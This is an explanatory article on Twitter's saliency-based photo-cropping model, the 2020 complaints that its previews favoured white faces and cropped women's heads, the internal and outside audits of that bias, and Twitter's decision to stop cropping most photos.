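# Twitter's image-cropping bias and the first algorithmic bias bounty

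## How Twitter cropped photos, and what users noticed in September 2020

From 2018, Twitter (now X) used a neural network to choose which part of a photo to show in the preview people saw while scrolling. The network predicted where people would look, and Twitter cropped the photo around the point with the highest prediction. In September 2020, users posted pictures with a white face and a Black face far apart, and found that the preview often kept the white face and cut out the Black one. Twitter studied the model, published its results in 2021 and stopped cropping most photos. In August 2021 it also ran the first algorithmic bias bounty, a contest that paid outsiders for finding further harms in the same model.

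### Why previews needed a crop

Twitter users have been able to share photos directly since 2011, and by 2018 they uploaded millions of images a day, in all shapes and sizes. Twitter cropped them to keep the timeline consistent and fit more tweets on the screen, according to its January 2018 engineering post *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*. Cropping also let several pictures share one tweet, as The Irish Times noted in *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*. The preview had an aspect ratio of 16:9, and readers had to click to see the rest. The blog Masters of Media pointed out in *Who gets previewed?* (2020) that someone who did not know this could mistake the crop for the whole picture.

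Before 2018, Twitter used face detection to centre each photo's preview on the most prominent face. Many photos contain no face, and the detector often missed faces and sometimes found one where there was none. When it found no face, the preview showed the middle of the image, which could look awkward.

Saliency prediction was meant to handle every photo in the same way. Saliency is how likely people are to look at a given part of an image. Researchers measure it with eye trackers, which record where a viewer's gaze rests, and a neural network can learn from these records to predict where people will look in a new picture. People tend to look at faces, text, animals, other objects and regions of high contrast. The new method would therefore still find most faces, and it could use other features to crop photos without faces.

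Twitter wanted to show the most important part of a photo, but importance is relative and hard to measure, so it predicted where people were likely to look instead. A network trained that way reproduces whatever viewing habits are in its data.

### From gaze data to a crop

The crop model had two parts: the neural network that predicted saliency, and a set of rules that turned its output into a crop. The network descended from DeepGaze II, an academic system for predicting gaze. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, set out the design and Twitter's changes to it. DeepGaze II starts from VGG-19, a large network that had already learned to recognise objects. The inner layers of VGG-19 respond to edges, textures and parts of things, and a small second network, the readout, combines those responses into one score for each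 point of the image. The system then blurs the scores and adds a bonus for points near the centre, because people tend to look there whatever the picture shows. Finally it converts the scores into probabilities:

$$Q(x,y \mid I) \propto \exp\big(R(U(F(I))) * G_\sigma + \log Q(x,y)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $F$ extracts the features, $U$ enlarges them to the size of the image, $R$ is the readout, $G_\sigma$ is the blur and $\log Q(x,y)$ is the centre bonus. The result is a saliency map, which gives the probability that a viewer's gaze lands on each point.

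DeepGaze II was too slow for Twitter, which had to process each photo as soon as a user uploaded it, so its engineers shrank the model. They used knowledge distillation to train a smaller network to imitate the averaged predictions of ten large ones. They then used Fisher pruning to remove, one at a time, the parts of the smaller network that contributed the least accuracy for the computation they used. Theis and colleagues reported a tenfold speedup with no loss of accuracy on a standard test. This was possible partly because a crop requires only a rough idea of where the salient regions are.

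The sources describe the training data slightly differently. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the company's own later study, lists the public datasets CAT2000, SALICON and MIT1003. Theis and colleagues had trained on SALICON and MIT1003 and kept CAT2000 for testing. The 2018 blog post mentions only "some third-party saliency data", a mismatch that Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane point out in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. The two descriptions may well refer to the same data, since public academic datasets are also third-party data. But the blog post names no dataset, so it is unclear whether Twitter used anything else.

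Yee and colleagues describe how the saliency map became a crop:

1. The software divided the image into a grid of points, and the network gave each point a saliency score.
2. The point with the highest score became the focal point. The software passed it on together with the desired aspect ratio, and repeated the procedure for each ratio that Twitter's apps and website needed.
3. If the scores on the left and right halves of the image nearly mirrored each other, the software ignored the focal point and cropped to the centre. To check this it reduced the map to a 10 by 10 grid and tested whether almost all the left–right differences were small.
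4. In all other cases it cut the image along one dimension only, either width or height, so that the focal point stayed inside the frame. Where a crop centred on that point would have run over the edge of the photo, it shifted the crop back.

Twitter's rules used the saliency map only to check for symmetry and to find the single highest-scoring point. Other cropping systems use the whole map, for instance by choosing the frame with the largest total saliency. Relying on one point hardly matters for an ordinary snapshot, but when a picture has two faces too far apart to fit in one frame, a tiny difference in score determines which person the reader sees.

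### The Zoom screenshots

The first widely shared example began with a complaint about Zoom, the video-conferencing service. Colin Madland, a white university manager in Vancouver, had a Black colleague whose head kept vanishing whenever he turned on a virtual background. Better lighting and a plain wall had not helped. During a meeting, Madland realised that Zoom was failing to detect his colleague's face and erasing it along with the room behind him. According to Computer Weekly's *Twitter investigates image cropping algorithm for racial bias*, Madland then posted screenshots of the call to Twitter, and the preview on a phone showed only Madland.

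"Geez...any guesses why @Twitter defaulted to show only the right side," he wrote. He flipped the image so that he appeared on the left, and the preview still showed him, so the crop was not simply defaulting to one side.

Accounts date the thread to either 18 or 19 September 2020, and both are right, depending on the time zone. Gizmodo Australia (2020) and the entry for *Incident 103* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, put it on the Friday, which was the 18th. The copy of his first tweet in International Business Times India's *White faces over black faces* (2020) is dated the 19th. A tweet's identification number encodes the time of posting. The first number that Yee and colleagues list for these complaints, apparently Madland's, corresponds to 00:33 on 19 September in Universal Time, which was 17:33 on the 18th in Vancouver.

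### McConnell and Obama

Less than a day later, the programmer Tony Arcieri deliberately tested what Madland had noticed by accident. He made two tall, narrow images, each with portraits of the Republican senator Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends and a long white gap between them. McConnell was at the top of one image and Obama at the top of the other. "Which will the Twitter algorithm pick: Mitch McConnell or Barack Obama?" he asked. The images measured about 600 by 3,000 pixels, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020). A 16:9 frame of that width is about 340 pixels high, so the preview could show only roughly a ninth of each image, which was too little to include both men.

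The crop showed McConnell both times. Users retweeted the post more than 76,000 times within days. Many proposed explanations other than race, and Arcieri and others then tested them.

| Change to the image | Face in the preview |
|---|---|
| Order of the portraits reversed | McConnell |
| Colours of the ties changed | McConnell |
| More Obamas added, white gap removed | McConnell |
| Colours of the whole image inverted | Obama |
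| Different photo of Obama, with a higher-contrast smile | Obama |

The last two rows suggest that contrast influences the crop. High contrast is one of the things that draw the eye, so the crop model gives high-contrast regions high scores. This could itself cause racial bias. If the lighting and exposure of ordinary photos give lighter faces more contrast, the model will favour white people even though nothing in its design refers to race.

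Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later ran the same image through other companies' croppers. Google's picked Obama, and Apple's placed its focal point on McConnell's red tie, so the photographs alone did not determine the result either.

### Hundreds of amateur tests

Other users tried pictures of stock-photo models, newsreaders, dogs, the cast of *Black Panther*, and Lenny and Carl, a white and a Black character from *The Simpsons*. In most of the examples that Hackaday collected in *Community Testing Suggests Bias in Twitter’s Cropping Algorithm* (2020), the preview showed the lighter face. In one, it showed a Black comedian made up as white instead of the same man without the makeup.

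The pattern did not always hold. *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020) reported two tests by the German broadcaster DW, one with the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger and one with the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise. Both times the preview hid the white man. The Next Web's *Why Twitter's image cropping algorithm appears to have white bias* (2020) also mentions users who varied the method and got inconsistent results.

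A second complaint was about male-gaze crops, in which the preview shows a woman's body and cuts off her head. Hackaday pointed to a case from January 2019, when previews of a set of pictures of AI commentators had focused on the men's faces and the women's chests. Anima Anandkumar, then director of AI research at the chip maker Nvidia, suspected the training data. She argued that if the people in the eye-tracking studies were mostly straight men, the model had learned to focus on the parts of women that those men looked at. "No one asks whose eyes are being tracked to record saliency," she wrote. Her explanation was a guess that researchers tested only later.

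Yee and colleagues record a third complaint, that users could not choose how their photos were cropped and that a bad crop could change what a post seemed to mean. This complaint would apply even if the model treated everyone alike.

### Prabhu's 92 trials

Users' tweets could not settle whether the crop model favoured one group. The model always produced the same crop for the same picture, so thousands of people repeating the McConnell–Obama test added no evidence to the first result. Any two portraits differ in lighting, expression and background as well as skin colour. Users were also more likely to post a preview that cut out a Black face than one that did not. A proper test required many different pairs, chosen in advance, with every result counted.

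Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias and later the lead author of the outside audit, tested the cropping that same weekend. He posted 92 images that each paired a white face with a Black one, using portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a public collection with standardised pose, lighting and expression. The preview showed the Black face 52 times and the white face 40 times.

This is the reverse of what the viral tweets suggested, but it is weak evidence, because the split between heads and tails in 92 tosses of a fair coin would be at least that uneven about one time in four. The portraits were also unlike the photos that people post, because they have plain white backgrounds. Darker skin stands out more against white, and Yee and colleagues suggest that this may explain the preference for Black faces.

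Prabhu had planned a much larger run through a dedicated account, @cropping_bias, but soon had doubts. He told VentureBeat for *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm* that people were already citing "the 40:52 ratio" as proof that the model was not racist, and he feared that more experiments would only help them. He had also come to think the goal itself was mistaken, and called unbiased saliency cropping "a pipe dream, and an ill-posed one at that". His worry about the ratio was justified, because when Gizmodo Australia (2020) asked Twitter about the accusations, its spokeswoman, Liz Kelley, cited an outside researcher's finding of a slight preference for Black faces.

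### Twitter's replies

On 20 September Kelley thanked the users who had raised the problem. She wrote that Twitter had tested the model before release and found no evidence of racial or gender bias, "but it’s clear that we’ve got more analysis to do". She promised to publish the work so that others could repeat it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-governmental organisation, told Höppner that releasing the code would achieve little, because the training data also shaped the model's behaviour.

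The Irish Times, carrying a report from the Guardian, wrote that Twitter had apologised. In the statement it quotes, Twitter admits that there is more to do but does not apologise. Dantley Davis, the chief design officer, first answered Madland by trying variations of the screenshot himself, and wondered whether facial hair or the brightness of the background explained the crop. By the end of the weekend he had gone further than the company's statement, calling the problem "100% our fault" (quoted in Goforth's *Twitter’s photo algorithm has been cropping out Black people*) and saying that Twitter should stop cropping images altogether.

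On 1 October, Twitter described its earlier tests in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Its staff had compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian faces, and men with women. In each trial they joined two faces into one image in random order, ran the saliency model and noted which face contained the point it scored highest. They ran 200 trials for each comparison. Twitter said that not publishing the method when it released the model had been an oversight, and maintained that its analyses so far had shown no bias.

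The method was sound, but with only 200 trials the margin of error was about seven percentage points either way, so the test would probably have missed a real preference of 55 to 45. Twitter's much larger 2021 study did find a preference for white faces.

In the same post, Twitter conceded that automatic cropping could do harm regardless of what the tests showed, and promised to rely on it less. It said people would have more control over their photos, and that photos would look the same in a published tweet as they had while the user was writing it, with exceptions for very long or very wide photos like the ones Arcieri had used. The change took effect for most users' photos in 2021.

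## Two audits of the crop model, by Twitter and by outside researchers

Twitter published its own study of the crop model in May 2021. Two of its three researchers, Kyra Yee and Uthaipon Tantipongpipat, worked on the company's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (the META team, unrelated to the company Meta). The researchers released their code with the paper, so outsiders could run the model on any picture instead of posting tweets and checking the previews. Prabhu and colleagues did this in an audit they presented at WACV, a computer-vision conference, in 2022. Both studies found that the model favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, but they differ widely on how strong those preferences were and how often the model produced male-gaze crops.

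### Demographic parity

When a preview has room for only one of two people, no crop is correct, so researchers cannot simply count the model's errors. They can count how often it picks each group. Demographic parity is the condition that, when one person from each of two groups appears in a picture, the model chooses each group equally often. Yee and colleagues express a failure of parity as a ratio. The model has a disparate impact on group $a$, compared with group $b$, if

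$$\frac{P(R=1 \mid A=a)}{P(R=1 \mid A=b)} \le 1-\epsilon$$

Here $R=1$ means the focal point falls on the person, $A$ is the person's group, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of inequality the tester will tolerate. Under perfect parity the ratio is 1.

The largest gap that Yee and colleagues highlight was between white women and Black men. The focal point fell on the white woman in 63.5% of pictures and on the Black man in the other 36.5%. With Black men as group $a$, the ratio is 0.365 / 0.635, or about 0.57, so the focal point fell on Black men a little more than half as often as on white women. That counts as disparate impact for any $\epsilon$ up to about 0.42. Yee and colleagues report how far each result lies from an even split, here 13.5 percentage points, and do not fix a value for $\epsilon$.

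### Twitter's test on celebrity portraits

Yee and colleagues collected 4,073 portraits of well-known people from Wikidata, the public database that supplies structured facts to Wikipedia, along with the gender and ethnic group that Wikidata's editors had recorded for each person. They left out photos from before 1950, to avoid black-and-white pictures, and sorted the ethnic groups into broader racial categories based on the US census. They then dropped every combination of race and gender with fewer than 100 portraits. Four groups remained: 1,348 Black men, 621 Black women, 606 white men and 213 white women. These add up to 2,788, so the 4,073 presumably includes people from the dropped groups.

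Like the test Twitter had described in October 2020, this one joined two random portraits side by side, but it used 10,000 draws instead of 200 for each of the six possible pairs of groups. Twitter's summary, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), gives most of the gaps below in rounded form, and the splits and ratios follow from them.

| Comparison | Points above 50% | Split | Ratio |
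|---|---|---|---|
| White women over Black men | 13.5 | 63.5 to 36.5 | 0.57 |
| Women over men | 8 | 58 to 42 | 0.72 |
| White women over Black women | 7 | 57 to 43 | 0.75 |
| White people over Black people | 4 | 54 to 46 | 0.85 |
| White men over Black men | 2 | 52 to 48 | 0.92 |

The preference for women was twice as large as the preference for white people, although the viral tweets had mostly been about race. The racial gap was much wider among women than among men. The McConnell–Obama picture paired a white man with a Black man, the comparison in which Twitter found the least bias.

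Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, but it covers only the variation from drawing photos at random from this set of portraits. With 213 white women and 10,000 draws, each woman's photo appeared about 47 times in every comparison. A different set of 213 photos could have shifted the results by more than a point.

The racial labels are another weakness. According to the supplement to Prabhu and colleagues' audit, "Black" covered African Americans and Yoruba people, while "white" covered Serbs, English people, Ukrainians, Greeks, Albanians, Armenians, Jews and Swedish-speaking Finns. Wikidata's editors do not record an ethnic group for everyone, so the white sample was an odd selection of white celebrities. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect an American idea of race, leave out non-binary people and fit mixed-race people badly. They also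 acknowledge that people of the same ancestry can look very different, and suggest that later studies use skin tone instead.

### Scoring the portraits separately

Because each test image joined two portraits, Yee and colleagues checked whether the joining itself affected the result. They first scaled all the portraits to the same height and ran 5,000 draws per pair. This removed the need for the black padding that the software had added beside shorter portraits in the main test. The results barely changed, so the padding cannot have caused the preferences.

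They then ran the model on each portrait alone and compared the highest scores. Women still outscored men by about as much as before. The racial gap shrank among women and reversed among men, with Black men now scoring higher than white men. The model's score for a face evidently depended on the rest of the picture, and the preference for white faces came largely from placing the two portraits in one image.

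It is hard to say which version is closer to what happened on Twitter. Users posted joined portraits like these, especially in September 2020, but neither version reproduces an ordinary photo of two people, where both have the same lighting and background.

### Three thousand copies of the McConnell–Obama format

Prabhu and colleagues wanted to know whether the viral picture was a fluke. They built 3,000 images in the same tall format, with a white gap between two faces. The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, which Prabhu had already used for his 92 trials. Its volunteers describe their own race and gender, and the researchers used only portraits with neutral expressions. Because the portraits are standardised, lighting and clothing could not favour one group as they might in celebrity photos.

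The researchers made 500 images for each pair of groups and ran them through Twitter's model and through cropping tools from Apple and Google. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for the group named first. Google's numbers do not add up to 500 because its crop sometimes showed only the white gap.

| Pair | Twitter | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women – Black women | 409–91 | 104–396 | 180–209 |
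| White men – Black men | 294–206 | 137–363 | 128–265 |
| White women – Black men | 448–52 | 111–389 | 99–299 |
| White men – Black women | 244–256 | 115–385 | 193–196 |
| White women – white men | 351–149 | 183–317 | 119–287 |
| Black women – Black men | 269–231 | 339–161 | 120–294 |

Twitter's model chose the white face in 1,395 (70%) of the 2,000 images that showed one white and one Black person, compared with 54% in Twitter's own study. But as in Twitter's study, the racial gap was much larger among women than among men, and white women were chosen most often.

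Two of the Twitter results, those comparing Black women with Black men and Black women with white men, are too close to show which group the model favored. With 500 images, chance alone can move an even split by about four percentage points either way. Prabhu and colleagues write that the model cut out Black faces far more often when Black women were paired with white men, but by their own counts it favored the Black woman in 256 images and the white man in 244.

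They also warn against relying on the exact numbers. While preparing the images, they found that changing the height-to-width ratio, the lighting or the shade of the background could "radically transform the survival ratios". A company could therefore make its model look fair, or a critic make it look terrible, by choosing the format. They regard the method as their main contribution. Prabhu's 92 trials, which used portraits from the same database, had tended toward the opposite result.

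A later test suggests that at least the direction of the bias was not specific to one format. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) ran Twitter's model on 22,500 pairs drawn from 739 faces, including those of Asian, Indian and Latino volunteers. They again stacked the faces with white space between them, but kept each portrait's original proportions because they had noticed that resizing affected the crop. They also measured skin colour in each image instead of relying on race. They gave each face a single score using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each pair counted as a game, and a face earned more points for beating a highly rated opponent.

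On average, light skin had a 60.7% chance of beating dark skin. Reddish skin had a 58.3% chance of beating yellowish skin, a difference that neither earlier audit could have detected. Light, reddish skin did best and dark, yellowish skin did worst.

### Apple and Google

Apple's tool favored Black faces at least as strongly as Twitter's favored white ones. It chose the Black face in 1,533 of the 2,000 images that paired a Black face with a white one, or 77%. These published counts contradict a 2022 interview with Birhane in Computer Vision News, which describes Apple's algorithm as preferring white faces. Apple's tool also favored white men over white women, whereas Twitter's model favored white women by more than two to one.

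Apple's software returns a coarse saliency map and a single preset crop, which the researchers could not adjust to Twitter's format. They instead enlarged the map, found its highest point and applied Twitter's cropping rules to that point. The results therefore compare only the two companies' saliency predictions, not the crops an iPhone user would have seen. Choosing a single point would also have exaggerated small differences in Apple's scores, as it did in Twitter's.

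Google's tool returned a finished crop, which the researchers used unchanged. It favoured Black faces in three of the four mixed-race pairings and was almost even in the fourth, between Black women and white men. In about a fifth of all the images it showed neither person, only the white gap between them. Prabhu and colleagues suspect a rule like Twitter's for symmetrical pictures. They saw the same thing on Facebook's desktop site and mobile app, but in a phone's web browser Facebook cut out the bottom face instead.

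All three companies' croppers failed demographic parity on the same pictures, but in different ways, so a preference for white faces is not an inevitable result of predicting saliency. It is harder to say why the croppers differed, because neither Apple nor Google had published as much detail about its training data as Twitter had.

### Does contrast explain the preference?

Yee and colleagues suspected that the model was responding to contrast. They noticed that most of the celebrity portraits had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. The focal point also often landed on an eye, and dark eyes stand out more against light skin. To explain the gender gap, they cited earlier research showing that women's faces contain more contrast than men's, partly because of make-up. Their own measurements fit this explanation, since women's portraits had higher peak scores than men's but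 their median scores were not similarly raised.

The model preferred lighter skin in both the 3,000 tall images and the 22,500 pairs that Thong and colleagues used, all of which had white space between the faces. If backgrounds were the main cause, the model should have favoured darker skin on white, as it did slightly in Prabhu's 92 trials. Background contrast may have added to the gap in Twitter's study, but it cannot explain the preference for lighter skin on white. It would fit Apple's results better, since Apple lists contrast among the things its saliency model responds to.

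This test doesn't rule out the explanation based on eyes, because the contrast between eye and skin is the same on any background. Yee and colleagues also offer evidence for that explanation from a small side experiment, in which the model preferred Asian faces to white ones about 60% of the time and to Black ones about 62% of the time, with a margin of error of four points. They argue that Asian and white people differ little in skin tone, but that Asian people tend to have darker eyes. They left the experiment out of their main results because they had too few Asian portraits. Neither audit changed only the eyes or skin in a picture, which would have been a more direct test.

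More recent work gives another reason to doubt that brightness contrast fully explains the audits' results. In *Human versus Computer Vision*, Sirotkina (2026) compared six saliency models. Twitter's own model was not among them, but one was a successor to the system on which Twitter had based its network. The predictions of the older models, which follow fixed formulas, depended mostly on local differences in brightness, while those of the four neural networks depended mostly on closeness to the centre of the image. But two faces placed symmetrically are equally close to the centre, so some other feature must have determined which face the model favoured in the audits.

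Yee and colleagues call their explanations speculative. They add that contrast would not excuse the result even if it were the cause, because photographers and engineers developed cameras and image processing around white skin.

### Male-gaze crops

The two audits seem to contradict each other most sharply on male-gaze crops. Yee and colleagues took 100 photos of women and 100 of men from their celebrity collection. Each photo was at least 1.25 times as high as it was wide, which made the body more likely to be visible, and the model had found more than one salient region in it. At most three crops in each group missed the head. Those crops usually focused on something like a sports jersey number or a badge, for men as well as women. The researchers saw the same pattern in a sample of ten women and ten men with more exposed skin, such as men with bare chests and women in low-cut tops.

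Prabhu and colleagues found male-gaze crops in 138 of 336 photos, or 41%. They started from bad crops that users had posted, many of which showed women on the red carpet at events such as the Emmys and the ESPYs, an American sports awards ceremony. They traced these pictures to Walt Disney Television's Flickr page and collected seven albums of similar ones. Every photo showed a woman's whole body in front of a backdrop covered in logos. The researchers judged each crop by eye.

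The model's focal points explain most of these crops. In some photos the focal point was on the woman's face, and the crop was fine. In others it was on an accessory or a logo level with her body, and the crop cut off her head. Sometimes it was on a logo that happened to be near her face, so the preview looked normal by chance. The model therefore missed the face in more photos than the 41% figure suggests. *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő's entry to Twitter's 2021 contest, reports that the model also focused on logos in pictures of household goods.

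The choice of photos accounts for much of the gap between 3% and 41%. Twitter's researchers sampled tall celebrity portraits with varied backgrounds, while the outside auditors chose the kind of picture that the model had already cropped badly. Even among those pictures, the failure rate ranged from 24 of 127 at the 2016 Emmys to 33 of 42 at that year's ESPYs. Neither 3% nor 41% is an estimate for Twitter as a whole. The 3% figure also comes from a small sample, and three failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

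The 41% also does not show that the model treated women differently from men, because the outside audit included no photos of men. A man in front of the same logos might have had his head cropped out just as often. Such crops were avoidable even with the logos. On the same 336 photos, Apple's saliency predictions always produced a crop centred on the face, and Google's crop cut off part or all of the face only three times. Prabhu and colleagues caution that seven albums and one crop format are too little to show that those tools are better in general.

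### Whose gaze the model learned from

The logos are evidence against Anandkumar's suggestion that the model had learned from straight men to focus on women's bodies, but they do not rule it out, because neither audit examined the eye-tracking data. Yee and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. It also applies to the racial preference, because they did not check whether the people whose eye movements were tracked had looked longer or more often at white faces.

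The available information about the data does not suggest that the viewers were mostly male. Strauch, Hoogerbrugge and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency models perform best for women’s and young adults' fixations*, report that CAT2000, one of the datasets Twitter lists, recorded the gaze of 80 women and 40 men, all aged 18 to 27. They also tested 21 saliency models, including DeepGaze II, against the gaze of 1,600 visitors to a science museum. The models predicted women's gaze slightly better than men's, and did best for people aged 18 to 29. The visitors all looked at the same picture, a collage, so the result is weak evidence of how people look at photos of women. The difference between the sexes may also have come from how much each looked at the centre of the picture, since a map that marked only the centre showed almost the same gap.

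Sirotkina's study covers many more pictures and 27,384 viewers. Different groups, such as Black and white Americans or younger and older adults, looked at much the same places. A saliency map built from one group's gaze predicted where that group looked only marginally better than a map built from everyone's gaze. The groups differed more in how long they looked: Black viewers spent about 12% longer on each place than white viewers did. Twitter's crop depended only on where people were predicted to look, so training the model on a more varied set of viewers might have changed few previews. The exceptions would be pictures in which two faces scored almost equally, where a marginal change could move the focal point from one person to the other.

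## Why Twitter removed the crop instead of correcting the model

Both audits found biases in the model. Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop using it to crop photos, rather than adjust it until it chose every group equally often. They argued that the rule for choosing the focal point made small biases larger, and that even a model with equal rates could do harm.

### Argmax bias

The argmax is the option with the highest score. Machine-learning systems usually output it because always giving the most probable answer produces the fewest errors when every question has one right answer. But when a preview can show only one of two people, there is no right answer, and their scores usually differ only slightly. Always taking the top score turns these small differences into large differences in outcome, an effect Yee and colleagues call argmax bias.

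Here is an invented example. Suppose that the top saliency scores of people in group A follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1.05, and those in group B follow one with a mean of 1.00. Both have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the two curves overlap almost completely. The software compares one random person from each group and always picks the higher score. The probability that it picks the person from group A is

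$$P(A > B) = \Phi\left(\frac{1.05 - 1.00}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.177) \approx 0.57$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Now suppose that the software chooses between the two people at random, in proportion to their scores. It then picks group A with an average probability of about 1.05 / (1.05 + 1.00), or 51%. The same scores produce a split of 57 to 43 under the first rule and 51 to 49 under the second. Twitter measured a split of 57 to 43 between white and Black women, so a gap in scores as small as this one could have produced it.

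The effect grows as the scores within each group vary less. If the standard deviation were 0.05 instead of 0.2, always taking the higher score would pick group A 76% of the time, while the proportional rule would still pick it only about 51%.

Argmax can only enlarge an existing gap. If both groups' scores followed the same distribution, the software would pick each group half the time, so argmax bias does not explain why white faces scored higher. Yee and colleagues left measuring how much of the disparity argmax bias caused to later work.

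Yee and colleagues also describe an effect of repetition. Everyone who uploaded a given photo got the same preview, and a few photos, from popular accounts or about controversial subjects, receive a very large share of all reposts. If such a photo shows two people and the preview always shows the same one, viewers may come to associate the event with that person and forget the other. In their example, a picture of several AI researchers, the upper and lower halves had almost equal scores, but the crop always showed the lower half. Using the second-highest-scoring point would have moved the crop to the upper half. They present the effect on viewers as a theory to test with user studies.

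Tests like the two audits cannot detect this effect because they weight every picture equally. Choosing the focal point at random would only partly reduce it. If the software chose once per upload, every retweet would still show the same person.

### What a model with equal rates would still get wrong

Representational harm comes from the way pictures or words depict a group or leave it out, rather than from the denial of a job, loan or service. Yee and colleagues draw on the scholar Kate Crawford, who counts stereotyping and under-representation among its forms. Representational harm can also lead to material harm. They cite research showing that searches for names that people perceive as Black were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records, which could keep someone from getting a job.

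Correcting the model to meet demographic parity exactly would have fixed under-representation, at least on average, but it would not have controlled which photos each group appeared in. Yee and colleagues ask how people would interpret the crop of a photo of one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned person if both were software engineers, and if both were criminals. A model that always showed the white engineer and the Black criminal would meet demographic parity if the two kinds of photo were equally common, but every crop would reinforce a stereotype.

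Male-gaze crops, which show a woman's body but cut off her head, would also remain a problem. Even if a model cut off men's heads as often as women's, the researchers considered the harm unequal because of the long history of treating women's bodies as sexual objects. If the software centered a crop on a woman's torso because of a number on her shirt, viewers would not know that.

Two further objections do not depend on rates and apply even to photos of landscapes. Saliency cropping relies on the assumption that every photo has one best crop, or at least an acceptable one, and that eye-tracking data can reveal it. It also gives the person who posts the photo no say, as users had complained in 2020. Twitter accepted this reasoning in its May 2021 summary of the study, where it expressed concern about representational harm even if the model treated all groups with "perfect equality". It concluded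 that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

The objection about control, however, applies equally to the face detection that Twitter used before 2018 and to a simple centre crop. Giving users control also mainly protects the person who posts the photo, who is often not the person in it. For example, a user can still crop a colleague out of a picture by hand.

Yee and colleagues also acknowledge that showing the whole picture prevents harm from editing but not from viewers' prejudices. They cite the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who sees self-representation as an essential tool against degrading images of Black women, and Jennifer Nash, who argues that it is not enough because viewers bring racial assumptions to whatever they see. Their example is the video of police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, which selective editing and the jurors' prejudices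 turned into evidence against him.

### Six ways to show a photo

Yee and colleagues compare six approaches, including the one Twitter was using. None involves retraining the neural network. The first three change only how the software uses the saliency map, and the others give the decision to the user or avoid cropping altogether.

| Approach | User's control | User's effort | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
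| Crop around the top-scoring point (Twitter's crop model) | None | None | Tiny differences in score decide who appears |
| Choose a point at random, in proportion to its saliency | None | None | The same photo can get different crops, and some show a dull part of it |
| Crop around the average of the salient points | None | None | The average can fall between two people; small edits move the crop |
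| User picks from several suggested points | Some | Grows with the number of suggestions | The suggestions may all be poor or close together |
| User sets the focal point | Full | One action per photo | A nuisance for people who do not care about the crop |
| No crop, with padding if necessary | The photo appears as posted | None | Very long or wide photos shrink until they are hard to read; padding wastes space |

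Equal treatment is not a sufficient goal. The averaging method would probably have placed the focal point of the McConnell–Obama picture in the white gap between the two men, which would have treated them equally but left both out of the crop.

Users would need to set only one focal point per photo, because the same point works for every aspect ratio. Yee and colleagues also suggest, as a compromise, cropping most photos automatically but asking the user to confirm the crop when the most salient points are far apart. This would interrupt people mainly for the kind of picture that caused the complaints in 2020. The researchers did not test any of the alternatives on users, and say that a proper comparison would require user studies, particularly with people from marginalised groups.

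Twitter's researchers preferred to show the original photo wherever possible. This requires no prediction about where to crop and no extra work from the user, and most photos are not so long or wide that they become unreadable when shown whole.

### The case for automatic cropping

Automatic cropping has benefits. A large platform receives too many photos for its staff to crop by hand, and each may need several versions for different screens. Yee and colleagues cite earlier research in which cropping helped people identify a picture's important content faster and produced thumbnails that users preferred to shrunken copies of the whole image. Removing the crop also meant losing some of the consistency that Twitter had introduced it to achieve, because tall photos take up more of the timeline.

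Yee and colleagues concede that automatic cropping could be more appropriate where the content is less sensitive, the audience smaller or the photos more alike. They oppose it on Twitter partly because people discuss social issues there and millions may see a single mistake. A shop that needs hundreds of shoe thumbnails faces little of this risk, and its staff can check the results before customers see them.

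Companies still sell automatic cropping tools. Adobe's *AutoCrop* uses deep learning to find the main subject of an image and fit it into thumbnails and banners. Customers can also list objects for it to prioritize, which gives them some of the control that Twitter's users lacked. But the same objections apply when a banner has room for only one of two people.

### What Twitter changed

In March 2021, Twitter began showing standard-shaped photos in full to some users of its iOS and Android apps. On 5 May it extended the change to everyone on those apps and added a preview to the tweet composer that showed how a photo would look in the timeline. MacRumors' *Twitter App for iOS Now Supports Larger Image Previews in Timeline* (2021) reported that photos with aspect ratios of 2:1 and 3:4 now appeared whole, though the website still cropped them.

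The results of the 2021 study cannot have been the original reason for this change, because Twitter had promised in October 2020 to rely less on cropping, before its tests had shown any bias. Twitter also wanted to make photos look better in the timeline, a reason unrelated to fairness. In *the twitter app will stop cropping photos in the timeline* (2021), Android Police welcomed the trial because people would no longer need an extra tap to see a tall picture, and called the old crop "annoying". The study supplied an argument for removing the crop model instead of repairing it, but Twitter was already moving away from cropping.

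The May launch left several kinds of cropping in place. It covered only tweets with a single image, according to Engadget's *Twitter is rolling out full-size image previews on mobile today*. Twitter cropped very tall or wide photos to the centre by default, as Elite Daily's *is twitter crop gone* explained, so their previews no longer depended on a prediction of where people would look.

In September, Twitter spokesperson Lindsay McCallum told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* that decommissioning the model was "a work in progress" and that bringing uncropped photos to the website would further reduce the company's dependence on it. The model was therefore still in use when outsiders examined it in the August 2021 contest. A spokesperson also told ZDNet, in a report that Hi-Network carries, that Twitter had mostly removed the model from its service.

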